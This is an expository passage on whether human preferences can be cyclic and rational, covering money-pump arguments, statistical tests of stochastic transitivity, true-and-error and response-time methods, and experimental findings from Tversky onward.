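Whether people have cyclic preferences is a separate question from whether those preferences are rational. LaValle and Fishburn (1988), in *Context-Dependent Choice with Nonlinear and Nontransitive Preferences*, argue that cycles should be taken seriously in theories of how people ought to choose. Baumann defends them with the example of Fred, who is about to buy a slice of pizza for $2. A plate of spaghetti costs $4 and a saltimbocca $6. Fred prefers spaghetti to pizza and saltimbocca to spaghetti, because an extra $2 hardly matters to him. But an extra $4 does matter, so he prefers the pizza to the saltimbocca.

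Baumann assigns a value of 0.3 to each step up in taste and subtracts 0.001 for a $2 difference in price, so Fred prefers spaghetti to pizza by 0.299, and saltimbocca to spaghetti by the same amount. Saltimbocca's advantage in taste over pizza is worth 0.6, but Baumann subtracts 0.799 for the $4 difference in price, so Fred prefers pizza by 0.199. Fred's cycle resembles that of Tversky's car buyer, but he notices every difference in price.

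According to Baumann, a cycle can be rational if a person judges by more than one standard and at least one of them is non-linear, meaning that doubling a difference does not double its importance. Fred meets both conditions, and Baumann thinks neither is a fault. Fred cannot be blamed for lacking a ranking, because there is none he ought to have. Baumann contrasts him with Kurt, who cares only about taste but prefers a banana to an apple, an apple to a peach and a peach to a banana. Kurt's preferences have no such explanation, and Baumann accepts that they are irrational.

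The weak point in Fred's case is its treatment of money. If he spends an extra $2 on Tuesday and another on Thursday because $2 hardly matters, he is $4 poorer, and by his own account $4 does matter. Money is useful for what it buys, and $4 buys the same whether he saved it in one choice or two. Small differences in money therefore add up whatever Fred's attitude, though Baumann could object that this assumes the point in dispute, that small differences must add up. Baumann's argument is more convincing for standards such as beauty, where nothing outside the person's own comparisons determines how much two small differences amount to.

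Baumann also restricts cycles to options that are all good or all bad. He reasons that a good option is better than a neutral one, which is better than a bad one, so a good option must be better than a bad one.

Accepting rational cycles also creates a problem for the principle of dominance, which is that a person should take whichever gamble gives a better result however things turn out. Suppose Fred can have one of two vouchers, and a draw with three equally likely results decides his meal. For the three results in order, the first voucher gives saltimbocca, spaghetti and pizza, and the second gives spaghetti, pizza and saltimbocca. Fred prefers the first voucher's meal whatever the draw, so by dominance he should choose that voucher. Yet both vouchers offer the same three meals with the same chances. Baumann concludes that anyone who accepts rational cycles has to modify the principle.

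Fred also has no best meal when all three are on offer. Bar-Hillel and Margalit count this among the drawbacks of cyclic preferences, along with the power they give to whoever controls the order of comparisons. Baumann answers that Fred should pick something, because he has good reason to eat lunch even if he has no reason to choose one meal over the others.

### What the money pump shows

Most people who call cyclic preferences irrational appeal to the money pump. Baumann first replies that a rational person would realise what was happening and refuse to trade. Humphrey notes that the same defence applies to people who feel regret, and Loomes and Sugden show that someone whose preferences between pairs are cyclic need not be exploited by a pump.

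Foresight is enough to save Mr. S. in the original story. He prefers full professor to associate, associate to assistant and assistant to full, and he starts as an assistant. Suppose the offers stop as soon as he declines one. He knows that if he accepts the second offer and becomes a full professor, he will then pay to be an assistant again. He would rather remain an associate, so he will decline the second offer. Knowing this, he accepts the first offer and stops there. He has paid $25 for a post he prefers to the one he had.

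But Gustafsson has argued that an exploiter can also use Mr. S.'s foresight against him. Suppose Mr. S. starts as a full professor and the head of department makes him three offers in turn. He can pay $25 now to keep his post for good. If he declines, he can become an associate professor for good. If he declines that too, he can either become an assistant professor or remain a full professor. Mr. S. sees that he would choose to become an assistant at the last stage, so he would choose to become an associate at the second. His first choice is therefore between paying $25 to stay a full professor and ending up an associate, and he pays. Yet he could have kept his post without paying by declining all three offers.

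He could still resist by deciding in advance to decline every offer and keeping to the plan. But he would then have to remain a full professor at the last stage, when he would rather be an assistant professor. So he can avoid the loss only by sometimes acting against his pairwise preferences.

Most philosophers accept intransitive indifference, and Baumann also points out that a trader can exploit it. But the coffee drinker with a threshold can protect herself by turning down swaps to which she is indifferent, whereas Mr. S. has to refuse something he strictly prefers.

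The money pump argument gives people a reason to revise cyclic preferences if they can, but it doesn't show that nobody has them. People can keep habits that cost them money, such as smoking.

### Error as the rival explanation

In *Intransitivity Is Invisible*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that apparent cycles are real for a different reason. He was responding to the philosopher Larry Temkin, who argues that moral intuitions are often intransitive. In one such case, a series of pains starts with three days of severe torture and ends with a hangnail that lasts for a very long time. Each pain seems worse than the one before because it is only slightly milder but lasts much longer, yet the hangnail seems better than the torture.

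Hanson compares the search for real cycles to looking for alien spaceships. If one person in a million mistakenly thinks they see a spaceship, and one in a billion really does see one, we can't learn from the reports that spaceships exist, because nearly all the reports are mistaken. Moral intuitions are also full of error, and error would produce about as many cycles as we observe even if moral truth were transitive. Since most of our intuitions are transitive, Hanson concludes that error is the best explanation of any particular cycle. He expects the same for choices among foods, films and charities, though he gives no data.

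The argument is strong for a single round of choices. Suppose that a person's preferences are truly cyclic for 1% of all sets of three foods, and that these sets always produce cycles. Suppose also that errors produce cycles in 20% of rounds with the other sets, as they did with the soups. If we see one cycle, the chance that it is real is only about 5%.

Repeating the question makes real cycles easier to detect. Someone choosing among the soups would produce the same cycle in three rounds only about 0.2% of the time. If we see this repetition with a set of foods, the chance that the cycle is real rises to about 84%. Real cycles are therefore undetectable only if we cannot repeat the question or if they are too weak to show up reliably.

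However, repetition removes only random errors. The people who watched the bars repeatedly made the same cycle of choices because their bias always favoured the frequent winner. If someone's choices among foods form the same cycle every time, we can rule out chance, but the cycle could still reflect either her preferences or a flaw in how she compares the foods.

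## How repeated choices can tell the explanations apart

Repeating the choices can show that a cycle is not due to chance, but not what causes it. To find the cause, we can work out which patterns of repeated choices each explanation rules out, then check whether people's choices show them.

### Conditions on choice probabilities

Suppose someone picks A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires her to pick A over C at least half the time too. Strong stochastic transitivity requires her to pick A over C at least as often as A over B, and at least as often as B over C. If she picks A over B and B over C each 70% of the time, but A over C only 60% of the time, she satisfies the weak condition and breaks the strong one.

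Thurstone's Case V implies the strong condition, because the utility gap between A and C is at least as large as the gap between A and B or between B and C. More generally, Si explains that choices satisfy the strong condition exactly when their probabilities depend only on where the two options lie on a single utility scale. If some pairs are harder to compare than others, a person with a consistent ranking may satisfy only the weak condition.

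The triangle inequality requires p(A,B) + p(B,C) + p(C,A) to lie between 1 and 2. Every mixture of consistent rankings satisfies it. We saw earlier that the sum cannot exceed 2, and if it were below 1, the sum for the opposite cycle would exceed 2. Regenwetter and colleagues recommend testing this condition instead of weak stochastic transitivity. They add a second adviser to their story, who picks A over B and B over C nine times in ten each, but A over C only seven times in ten. No mixture of rankings can produce these figures, because A would rank below B at most 10% of the time and B below C at most 10% of the time, so A would have to rank above C at least 80% of the time.

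| What produces the choices | Strong condition | Weak condition | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed threshold, with a fair coin for ties | Fails only through exact ties | Fails only through exact ties | Holds |
| Thurstone's Case V or the logistic curve | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Noise that depends on the distance between options | Can fail | Holds | Holds |
| One ranking, with a separate error rate below half for each pair | Can fail | Holds | Can fail |
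| A mixture of rankings without errors | Can fail | Can fail | Holds |
| A mixture of rankings with errors | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |
| A steady cyclic preference, with error rates below half | Fails | Fails | Fails if the three error rates add up to less than 1 |

The conflict view appears in several rows because its predictions depend on how a person combines her component utilities. If she adds them up with fixed weights, she behaves like anyone else with a single utility function. If she acts on one component at a time, her choices are a mixture of those each component would make. If she picks whichever option more components favor, her preferences can be cyclic.

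The exact ties in the threshold row are a technicality. Our coffee drinker tossed a coin between cups A and B and between B and C, so she picked B over A half the time and C over B half the time. The weak condition then requires her to pick C over A at least half the time, but she always picked A. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) counts this pattern as a violation. If she picked C over B 49% of the time instead, there would be no violation, and no realistic experiment could detect the change.

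The triangle inequality also holds for distance-based noise. In He and Natenzon's model, p(A,C) is never below the smaller of p(A,B) and p(B,C). Adding those two probabilities and subtracting p(A,C) therefore gives at most the larger of the two, which cannot exceed 1, the upper limit in the triangle inequality. So if someone with a single ranking breaks the triangle inequality, her errors must vary between pairs in a way that no distance between options can explain.

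### Why no single condition is enough

An even mixture of three rankings, like the first adviser's, gives p(A,B) = p(B,C) = p(C,A) = 2/3. This breaks weak stochastic transitivity, because she picks A over C only a third of the time. But the three probabilities add up to 2, the most the triangle inequality allows. A researcher who tested only the weak condition would wrongly conclude that her preferences were cyclic.

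Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe someone who would mislead a researcher testing only the triangle inequality. She always ranks A above B and B above C, but she picks the wrong option 5% of the time between A and B, 5% between B and C, and 25% between A and C. Her probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A are therefore 0.95, 0.95 and 0.25, which add up to 2.15, above the limit of 2. Her choices break the triangle inequality, although they satisfy the weak condition and her ranking never changes.

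The second adviser's choices have the same explanation. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) obtains exactly her figures from a single ranking with error rates of 10%, 10% and 30%, although Regenwetter and colleagues thought that her rationality could be questioned. For the same reason, the violations of the triangle inequality reported in *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) do not by themselves show that preferences are cyclic.

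Inferring a cyclic preference only when both conditions fail can still be a mistake, because a mixture of rankings with errors can break both. In an example from Si, one person ranks the options C, A, B and another ranks them B, C, A. The first picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 40% and C over A 90%. The second makes the same choices 40%, 90% and 90% of the time. The averages are 65%, 65% and 90%, which break the weak condition, and their sum of 2.2 breaks the other. One person who alternated between these two rankings would produce the same averages.

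Cyclic preferences can also satisfy the triangle inequality. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) compares two imaginary people who both answer all three questions in each of 100 rounds.

| Answers in a round | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking A, B, C | 33 | 0 |
| Ranking B, C, A | 34 | 0 |
| Ranking C, A, B | 33 | 0 |
| Cycle: A over B, B over C, C over A | 0 | 66 |
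| Opposite cycle | 0 | 34 |
| **Total for A over B** | 66 | 66 |
| **Total for B over C** | 67 | 66 |
| **Total for C over A** | 67 | 66 |

The first person is consistent in every round and the second in none, yet their totals are almost identical, so no test that uses only the totals could tell them apart. They differ in which answers occur together, so researchers need to record and analyse whole rounds.

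Sampling error is a further difficulty. Researchers usually assume that weak stochastic transitivity holds and look for evidence against it. Toyoda points out that failing to find such evidence does not show that the condition holds, because the experiment may have been too small. In Toyoda's test, researchers assume that the condition does not hold and conclude that it does only if the data are strong enough. If someone picks the better option in exactly 60% of trials for each of three pairs, researchers need about 105 trials per pair to reach that conclusion at the usual 5% level.

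### Asking twice in one session

A person may give different answers to the same question because she makes errors or because her preferences change. To separate these causes with Birnbaum's true-and-error model, researchers ask each question twice within a short session, with other questions in between, and repeat this over many sessions. The model assumes that her true preferences may change between sessions but not within one, so if she gives two different answers to a question in the same session, at least one must be an error.

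Let s be the share of sessions in which she truly prefers A to B, and let e be the probability that she picks the wrong option. If her errors are independent, the possible pairs of answers have these probabilities:

- A both times: s(1 − e)² + (1 − s)e²
- B both times: se² + (1 − s)(1 − e)²
- One of each: 2e(1 − e)

The last expression does not contain s, so we can calculate the error rate from the rate of reversals within sessions alone. If she contradicts herself in 18% of sessions, her error rate is 10%. We can then work out s from how often she picks A.

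Two people who both pick A 74% of the time can therefore look quite different.

| Person | A both times | B both times | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers A in 80% of sessions, errs 10% of the time | 65% | 17% | 18% |
| Always prefers A, errs 26% of the time | 55% | 7% | 38% |

Someone who cannot tell A from B and tosses a coin will give one of each answer in half the sessions.

To test transitivity, the researcher asks about each pair of three options twice in each session. There are eight possible patterns of true preference, two of which are cycles. The researcher estimates how often the person has each pattern, along with a separate error rate for each pair, and then checks whether the model fits significantly worse without the two cycles.

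The person who errs 5%, 5% and 25% of the time picks A over B, B over C and C over A in about 23% of rounds. But she picks that cycle in both rounds of a session only about 5% of the time, because she would have to make the same error twice. Someone who made no errors but truly had the cyclic preference in 23% of sessions would pick the cycle in both rounds of all those sessions.

Many other tests assume that choices are independent and identically distributed, meaning that one answer doesn't help predict the next and the probability of picking A stays the same throughout the experiment. Regenwetter and colleagues made this assumption in their statistical test, but it fails if preferences drift. Someone who prefers A for ten sessions and then B for ten will pick each about half the time, but her answers will come in long runs. Treating each answer as a separate piece of evidence would then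 make the result look more certain than it is.

Birnbaum checks for drift by comparing sessions that are close together with sessions that are far apart. If preferences drift, more answers should change between sessions that are further apart, whereas if preferences are steady and only errors vary, the gap should make no difference. Some behaviour does change during an experiment. For example, *Risky decision making* reports that people violated stochastic dominance, the rule against picking a clearly worse gamble, less and less often.

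Assuming independence can also hide a cyclic preference. In another invented case from Birnbaum, a person answers all three questions 200 times. She picks A over B in 79.5% of rounds, B over C in 60% and C over A in 59.5%. These figures add up to 1.99, so a mixture of rankings could produce them. But she gives all three of these answers together in 71 rounds, and the best model with independent choices predicts only 55. The data almost exactly match what we would expect from a person who has the cyclic preference about two-thirds of the time, ranks the options A, C, B the rest of the time and makes errors in about a fifth of her choices. The best true-and-error model without cycles fits badly.

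The true-and-error model's weak point is its assumption that preferences do not change within a session. If someone changes her mind halfway through, the model counts the change as an error. If she remembers her earlier answer and repeats it, she will seem to make fewer errors than she does. Birnbaum reports that when researchers simulated violations of the model's assumptions, the tests detected the violations and still correctly distinguished transitive from intransitive preferences. *Dominance and transitivity* (Birnbaum, 2023) also extends the model to allow two error rates for each question. But a person who makes the same mistake every time never contradicts herself, so the model treats her mistake as a preference.

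### Timing the choices

How quickly people choose is also evidence. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use the common finding that people decide faster the more strongly they prefer one option. Errors are most likely when a person barely prefers one option to the other, so mistaken choices should tend to be slow. If a cycle comes from error, at least some of the choices in it should be slow.

*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) points out that choice probabilities alone do not reveal a preference unless we know something about the noise. In our earlier example of lopsided errors, B won 60% of comparisons although it was worse on average. But whenever B won, it was by 0.1, whereas A won by 1, so she should choose A much faster than B.

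The method turns this idea into an inequality. Let F(A,t) be the share of her choices of A over B that take no longer than t seconds, and F(B,t) the same share of her choices of B over A. Her choices reveal that she likes A at least as much as B if, at every time limit t,

p(A,B) × F(A,t) ≥ p(B,A) × F(B,t).

The left side is the probability that she picks A within t seconds, and the right side is the same for B. So she must pick A at least as often as B within any time limit. Suppose that in 100 trials she picks A 15 times and B 5 times within one second, A 40 and B 20 within two seconds, and A 60 and B 40 overall. If A also leads at every other time limit, she prefers A. If B led among the fastest choices, we could draw no conclusion, even though she picks A more often overall.

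On each trial she feels a preference equal to her underlying preference plus a random error. The method assumes that she always chooses faster when the feeling is stronger and that the errors average zero. The choices she makes within a time limit are then the ones where her feeling exceeded a certain strength. If A leads at every time limit, then whatever strength we pick, her feeling for A exceeds it at least as often as her feeling for B does. Her average feeling must therefore favour A or be neutral, and because the errors average zero, this average is her underlying preference.

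The inequality shows that a cycle is real only if it holds for every pair in the cycle and the lead is strict at some time limit for at least one pair. The first adviser would fail this test if her speed depended on how far apart two places were in her ranking. She prefers A to B by one step on Mondays and Fridays but B to A by two steps on Wednesdays, so her choices of B would be her fastest and the inequality would not hold. More generally, if someone switches between utility functions, her average strength of preference for A over B is A's average utility minus B's, and such differences cannot form a cycle.

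The method is often inconclusive. In one experiment that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reanalysed, two participants each had majority choices that formed a cycle, but the response times revealed cyclic preferences in only one of them. Any preference the method reveals agrees with the majority of choices, so apart from exact ties it finds cycles only where weak stochastic transitivity fails. It also needs plenty of data. If someone picks B in 6 trials out of 20, the researcher has only six response times to estimate how quickly that person chooses B.

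Response times depend not only on strength of preference but also on how cautious a person is, how long she takes to read the options and whether she starts out leaning towards one of them (*ResponseRank*, 2025). *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) notes that in some hard tasks, errors are often faster than correct answers. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues respond to concerns about inattention by arguing that distracted people usually take longer, so their errors would be slow, as the method assumes. This does not address quick mistakes, such as those of someone who hurriedly picks whichever gamble has the larger prize. She will choose it both often and fast, even if she would choose differently after thinking about the probabilities.

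Alós-Ferrer and colleagues say that no model of noisy choice with transitive preferences can explain the cycles they identify. This is true of models in which errors average zero and stronger preferences lead to faster choices, but it does not rule out a systematic bias, like that of the people who favoured the stream of bars that won more often.

Response times can also help show which of two options a person prefers when she has never compared them. If she picks C over A slowly and C over B quickly, she probably likes A more than B, because the slower choice suggests that A is closer to C in value. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer show that this inference is valid if errors are symmetric and the researcher compares particular percentiles of the response times instead of averages.

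### Small improvements

When someone cannot decide between two options, she may be unable to notice the difference in utility between them, or she may have conflicting standards she cannot reconcile. In both cases she may pick each option half the time. A researcher can often tell the two cases apart by improving one option slightly.

The discount on pizza was a test of this kind. Our diner would always choose the discounted pizza over the same pizza at full price. If she still cannot decide between the discounted pizza and salmon, she did not value salmon and the full-price pizza exactly equally.

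However, a single improvement does not rule out a threshold. Suppose she notices only utility differences greater than 1, and the pizza has a utility of 5 and the salmon 5.8. A discount that raises the pizza's utility to 6.1 is noticeable when she compares the two pizzas, but the discounted pizza is only 0.3 better than the salmon, so she still cannot choose between them. A second increase of the same size raises the pizza to 7.2, and she now prefers it to the salmon. Two noticeable improvements are always enough, because the salmon can be at most one threshold above the original pizza, and the twice-improved pizza is more than two thresholds above the original. If she still cannot decide after two such improvements, no fixed threshold explains her indecision.

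Someone who prefers one meal to another only when it is at least as good on taste, health and cost will remain undecided however much the pizza is discounted, because the salmon is still healthier. But a large enough improvement can resolve other conflicts between standards. Suppose someone adds up the scores from our earlier table but is unsure whether to count each health point once or one and a half times. Pizza leads by 17 to 16 if health points count once, and salmon leads by 20.5 to 18 if they count one and a half times. If each discount adds a point to pizza's cost score, she will still be undecided after two discounts. After three, pizza leads on either weighting.

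The test therefore does not always show what kind of conflict is present. Philosophers often use small improvements to argue that some options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that the test cannot distinguish incomparability from vagueness about what counts as "better". The diner's uncertainty about how much weight to give health may be this kind of vagueness.

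Noise that varies between pairs can produce similar results. Someone may easily tell two pizzas apart but make many errors when comparing pizza with salmon. In that case, each increase in the pizza's discount should make her a little more likely to pick it. If she instead has no preference and chooses at random, the probability should stay at one half until the discount is large enough to make her prefer the pizza. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to offer several sizes of discount and repeat each choice many times.

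### Why few cycles prove little

Rubinstein and Segal (2012) point out in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons* that people who choose by a random procedure produce few cycles, so someone who rarely produces a cycle does not necessarily have consistent preferences.

Rubinstein and Segal consider someone who compares two lotteries by imagining one outcome of each and picking the lottery with the better outcome. Lottery A always pays $2. Lottery B pays $4 a third of the time and $1 otherwise, and lottery C pays $3 two-thirds of the time and nothing otherwise. If she imagines new outcomes for every comparison, she picks A over B with probability 2/3, B over C with probability 5/9 and C over A with probability 2/3. In a round of all three comparisons, her choices form a cycle, in one direction or the other, with probability 8/27, or about 30%. Rubinstein and Segal prove that this is the highest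 rate the procedure can produce with any three lotteries that have no tied outcomes. With any such lotteries, she therefore appears consistent in at least 70% of rounds, although she never consults a ranking of them.

Her memory and the order of the questions can make cycles rarer still. If she remembers each imagined outcome only until the next comparison, the highest possible rate of cycles falls to a quarter. If each lottery has only two outcomes and someone else chooses the best order for the comparisons, the rate falls to at most one in sixteen.

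Consistent answers are less likely to arise by chance when researchers offer more options. Someone who tosses a coin for every pair produces a consistent ranking 75% of the time with three options, but only about 12% of the time with five and 0.2% with seven. Consistent answers about seven options are therefore much better evidence of a ranking than consistent answers about three.

With more options, however, the number of cycles is a poor measure of how inconsistent someone is. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine a person who prefers the larger of any two whole numbers from 0 to 101, with one exception. If she prefers 0 to 2, her preferences contain one cycle of three numbers. If she instead prefers 0 to 101, they contain 100 such cycles, one for each number in between. Yet in both cases, changing her answer about one pair would make her ranking consistent.

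## What experiments on human choice have found

By the late 1960s, at least seven published experiments had looked for violations of weak stochastic transitivity in people's preferences, and none had found a significant one. Tversky thought cycles would appear if he chose the options carefully. He asked only whether an experimenter could produce cycles reliably, and under what conditions, and did not claim that preferences are usually cyclic. Most later experiments used options like his, so they are better evidence on whether cyclic preferences exist than on how common they are.

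### Tversky's five gambles

In his main experiment, Tversky offered people five gambles, each of which paid a single prize or nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so small differences in chance were hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to ignore the difference in chance between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize, but to choose the better chance when the difference was large. This rule, called a lexicographic semiorder, produces a cycle of preferences.

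In a preliminary session, 18 Harvard students chose three times between each pair of neighbouring gambles and three times between a and e. Tversky kept the eight who preferred the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs but preferred e to a. Someone who tossed a coin for every choice would pass this screening about 16% of the time, so eight is well above the three or so students expected by chance.

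The eight students returned once a week for five weeks. In total, each student chose 20 times from each of the ten possible pairs of gambles, with other gambles mixed in to stop them remembering their answers. At the end of each session, they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

The first student took the larger prize 81% of the time when the gambles were one step apart, 65% at two steps, 43% at three and 15% at four. More often than not, then, this student chose a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e, but also e over a. Six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the direction Tversky had predicted, and he judged the result statistically significant for five of them.

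One student explained afterwards that he chose by the prize when the gambles were close and by the chance of winning when they were far apart. When asked whether this could make his choices intransitive, he said he did not think so but was not sure. When Tversky explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain that their own preferences satisfied it.

The size of the steps between gambles affected how many students passed the screening. Tversky gave the screening questions to 36 other students with three sets of gambles. Thirteen passed with the original set, eight when he made the steps in the prize smaller, and six, about as many as coin tossing would produce, when he doubled the steps in probability.

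Tversky also ran an experiment without gambles, in which students chose which of two applicants a college should admit. The applicants had scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills, and those with higher intellectual ability always scored lower on the other two. After a preliminary session, Tversky kept 15 of 36 students and built a set of five applicants to suit each student's apparent threshold. The students judged each pair three times, and 31% of triples were intransitive, compared with the 20% he would have expected from people with consistent preferences and some noise.

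When shown his own cycles, one of these students said "I must have made a mistake somewhere". But when Tversky described the lexicographic semiorder to him, he called it "a reasonable way to make choices" and thought he had probably used it before. Since he accepted the rule but not the cycles it led to, it is hard to say whether they were errors.

### One significant cycle or five

In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne found a flaw in Tversky's statistics. Weak stochastic transitivity is a set of inequalities, so his test statistic does not follow the standard distribution. With the correct distribution, only one of the eight students showed a statistically significant violation. Regenwetter and colleagues counted more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of the correction. In 2005 a Bayesian analysis by Myung and colleagues again favoured Tversky's conclusions over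 the other models they considered, though these did not include mixtures of rankings.

Regenwetter and colleagues then tested the mixtures against Tversky's data. Tversky's first student chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60%, and e over a 85%. These add up to 2.15, above the limit of 2 for any mixture. But with only 20 choices per pair, the student's excesses over the limit could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.34). Six of the eight students exceeded the limit somewhere, but only one did so clearly (p = 0.01), and another was borderline (p = 0.05). Since Tversky had picked these eight from 18 for their tendency to produce cycles, Regenwetter and colleagues suggest that the one clear case may also have arisen by chance. In 18 independent tests, at least one result that extreme would occur by chance about 17% of the time.

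They also ran a new experiment with 18 unscreened students at the University of Illinois. It used Tversky's gambles with prizes updated to $22.40–$28.00, a second set of cash gambles, each with an average payout of $8.80, and a set with prizes such as 40 coffees or 15 sandwiches. Each student made 818 choices, including 20 for every pair in each set. They ran one test for each student and set, and only two of the 54 rejected the hypothesis that the student's choices came from a mixture of consistent rankings.

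Two rejections in 54 tests is about what chance would give at the 5% level, but both came from the same student, in the two cash sets, each with a p-value below 0.01. False rejections would not usually both come from one person, so this student probably did something that a mixture of rankings cannot explain.

What the result shows about the other 17 students depends on how well the test can detect cyclic preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues simulated 1,000 sets of choice probabilities that no mixture of non-cyclic preferences could produce, and their test rejected 77% of them. But they drew these sets at random from all the possibilities, and a person whose preferences are cyclic only some of the time may be much harder to detect. They accept that a mixture that includes cyclic preferences might also fit their data, but prefer their own model because it is simpler.

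Birnbaum reanalysed their data in 2012 and found that the answers broke the test's assumption of independence, which Regenwetter and others disputed.

### Looking at the pattern across pairs

Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2020), in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, revisited Tversky's experiment and six replications, including two of their own from 1977. Ranyard had shown people the chances of winning as numbers instead of discs and still found cycles, so the cycles did not depend on the discs being hard to read. Montgomery had asked people to think aloud, and they described weighing a loss in probability against a gain in the prize, which is what Tversky's additive difference model assumes.

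The tests described above treat each pair of gambles separately. Ranyard and colleagues instead used the number of steps between the gambles, d, which runs from 1 to 4. They assumed that a person's strength of preference for the larger prize is a₀ + a₁d, and that the logistic curve converts this strength into the probability of choosing the gamble with that prize. If the strength changes sign between one step and four, the person prefers the larger prize when the gambles are few steps apart and the better chance when they are many steps apart, or the reverse, and her preferences are cyclic. Because the model has only two numbers to estimate instead of ten, it can detect a gradual switch like that of Tversky's first student, which no single pair would establish.

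The next table shows how many people had cyclic preferences according to this method in the five experiments that reported data on all participants or, in Tversky's case, on all who passed the screening. The last column shows how many of those people also had cyclic preferences according to other researchers' stricter Bayesian tests.

| Experiment | People | Cyclic according to Ranyard and colleagues | Also cyclic in stricter tests |
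|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky, 1969 | 18 | 5 | 3 |
| Tsai and Böckenholt, 2006 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Kalenscher and colleagues, 2010 | 30 | 14 | 7 |
| Regenwetter and colleagues, 2011 | 18 | 4 | 1 |
| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober, 2014 | 29 | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 36 | 17 |

The totals of 36 and 17 differ mostly because the tests require different amounts of evidence. Ranyard and colleagues count someone as cyclic if the best estimate of her switching point falls between one step and four, even if the true point could lie just outside that range. The stricter tests count someone as cyclic only if there is strong evidence against every consistent alternative, which 20 choices per pair often don't provide. For the 19 people who make up the difference, a consistent ranking with noise, or a mixture of rankings, fits about as well as a cyclic preference. The true figure for gambles like these probably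 lies between the two totals.

Many of the people with consistent choices looked at only the prize or only the chance of winning, without weighing one against the other. In the new experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues, eight of the 18 students either nearly always took the larger prize or nearly always took the better chance, which made their choices transitive. Across the seven experiments, about 15% of participants fitted none of the simple models, including the cyclic ones.

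### Choosing the likely winner

In 2018 Butler and Pogrebna tried a different recipe for cycles. They supposed that people might choose whichever gamble was more likely to pay more than the other. One of their sets had three gambles, each with three equally likely prizes in pounds:

- X pays 15, 15 or 3.
- Y pays 10 whatever happens.
- Z pays 27, 5 or 5.

X beats Y two times in three, as Y does Z. If X and Z are played separately, Z beats X five times in nine, because Z wins whenever it pays 27 and also when it pays 5 and X pays 3. Someone who always picked the option more likely to win would therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X.

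Butler and Pogrebna offered 11 sets of this kind to 100 people. Everyone answered all the questions twice, and in between they ranked the three gambles in each set. Some people produced cycles, but more of the cycles ran opposite to the predicted direction.

Butler and Pogrebna's original analysis relied on weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, instead used the repeated answers to estimate the error rates. Eight of the 11 sets showed significant signs of cyclic preferences, and in three of them the evidence for the unpredicted cycle was convincing. Birnbaum estimated that this cycle was the true preference of 51%, 34% and 38% of people in those three sets. The average over all 11 sets was 18%.

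The unpredicted cycle, Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z, fits regret theory better than the likely-winner rule. Someone who takes Y over Z might get 10 when Z would have given her 27. If large regrets count disproportionately, that regret could outweigh the two smaller ones she risks by taking Z.

The ranking task also seems to have changed some people's answers. In the set above, 59 people gave the unpredicted cycle the first time and 39 did so after they had ranked the gambles. Birnbaum's model does not allow for such changes and fitted this set badly, so the 51% is less reliable than the other two estimates. Some people may have revised a preference once they had to put the gambles in order, or they may have remembered their ranking and tried to be consistent with it.

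### Thirty rounds with the same person

An estimate that 18% of a group have cyclic preferences could mean that a few people always have them or that many people sometimes do. To find out which, Birnbaum gave 24 students four of Butler and Pogrebna's most productive sets and asked every question twice in each of 30 short sessions. He excluded two students who answered almost at random.

Of the remaining 22, seven showed significant signs of cyclic preferences at least part of the time. Three had the likely-winner cycle, one of them in an estimated 95% of cases. The other four had the opposite cycle in 8% to 33% of cases. For 20 of the 22, the most frequent pattern was a consistent ranking, and the most common such ranking was to prefer whichever gamble had the narrower range of prizes.

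Fourteen students changed their preferences during the experiment. One of them gave mostly consistent answers for 21 sessions and then switched to the likely-winner cycle, which all 192 of their choices in the last eight sessions followed. Yet over the whole experiment, the three choice probabilities added up to between 1.5 and 1.8 in every set, well within the limits for a mixture of rankings. Testing the triangle inequality over all sessions would therefore have missed one of the clearest cyclic patterns in the data, because the totals included the earlier, mostly consistent choices.

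The cycles are harder to interpret because the students finished all 30 sessions within two hours, or about four minutes per session. At that pace, they could easily remember an answer, or settle on a rule and stop thinking about the prizes.

Birnbaum also included two questions in which one gamble paid at least as much as the other whatever happened. One question offered prizes of $12, $12 and $8 against $10, $10 and $7. Five students took the worse gamble more than half the time. Two of the five did so every time, and they answered repeated questions the same way 99% of the time. These two presumably did not want less money, but seem to have chosen the narrower range of prizes without comparing the amounts. Some of the cycles could be repeated mistakes of the same kind.

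The rates also differed greatly between the two studies. In the set with X, Y and Z, Birnbaum estimated that 2% of his students' preferences followed the regret-like cycle, compared with 51% for Butler and Pogrebna's participants. Birnbaum used the same prize amounts, but in dollars instead of pounds. Both studies found cyclic preferences, but we should not expect either rate to hold elsewhere.

### Cycles made of fast choices

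Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used response times, which the earlier disputes had left out, to reanalyse two experiments with lotteries that each paid one prize or nothing. In the first, 60 people each made 960 choices, covering 20 pairs of lotteries. In the second, the experiment by Kalenscher and colleagues in the table above, 30 people each chose 20 times between the lotteries in each of ten pairs while lying in a brain scanner.

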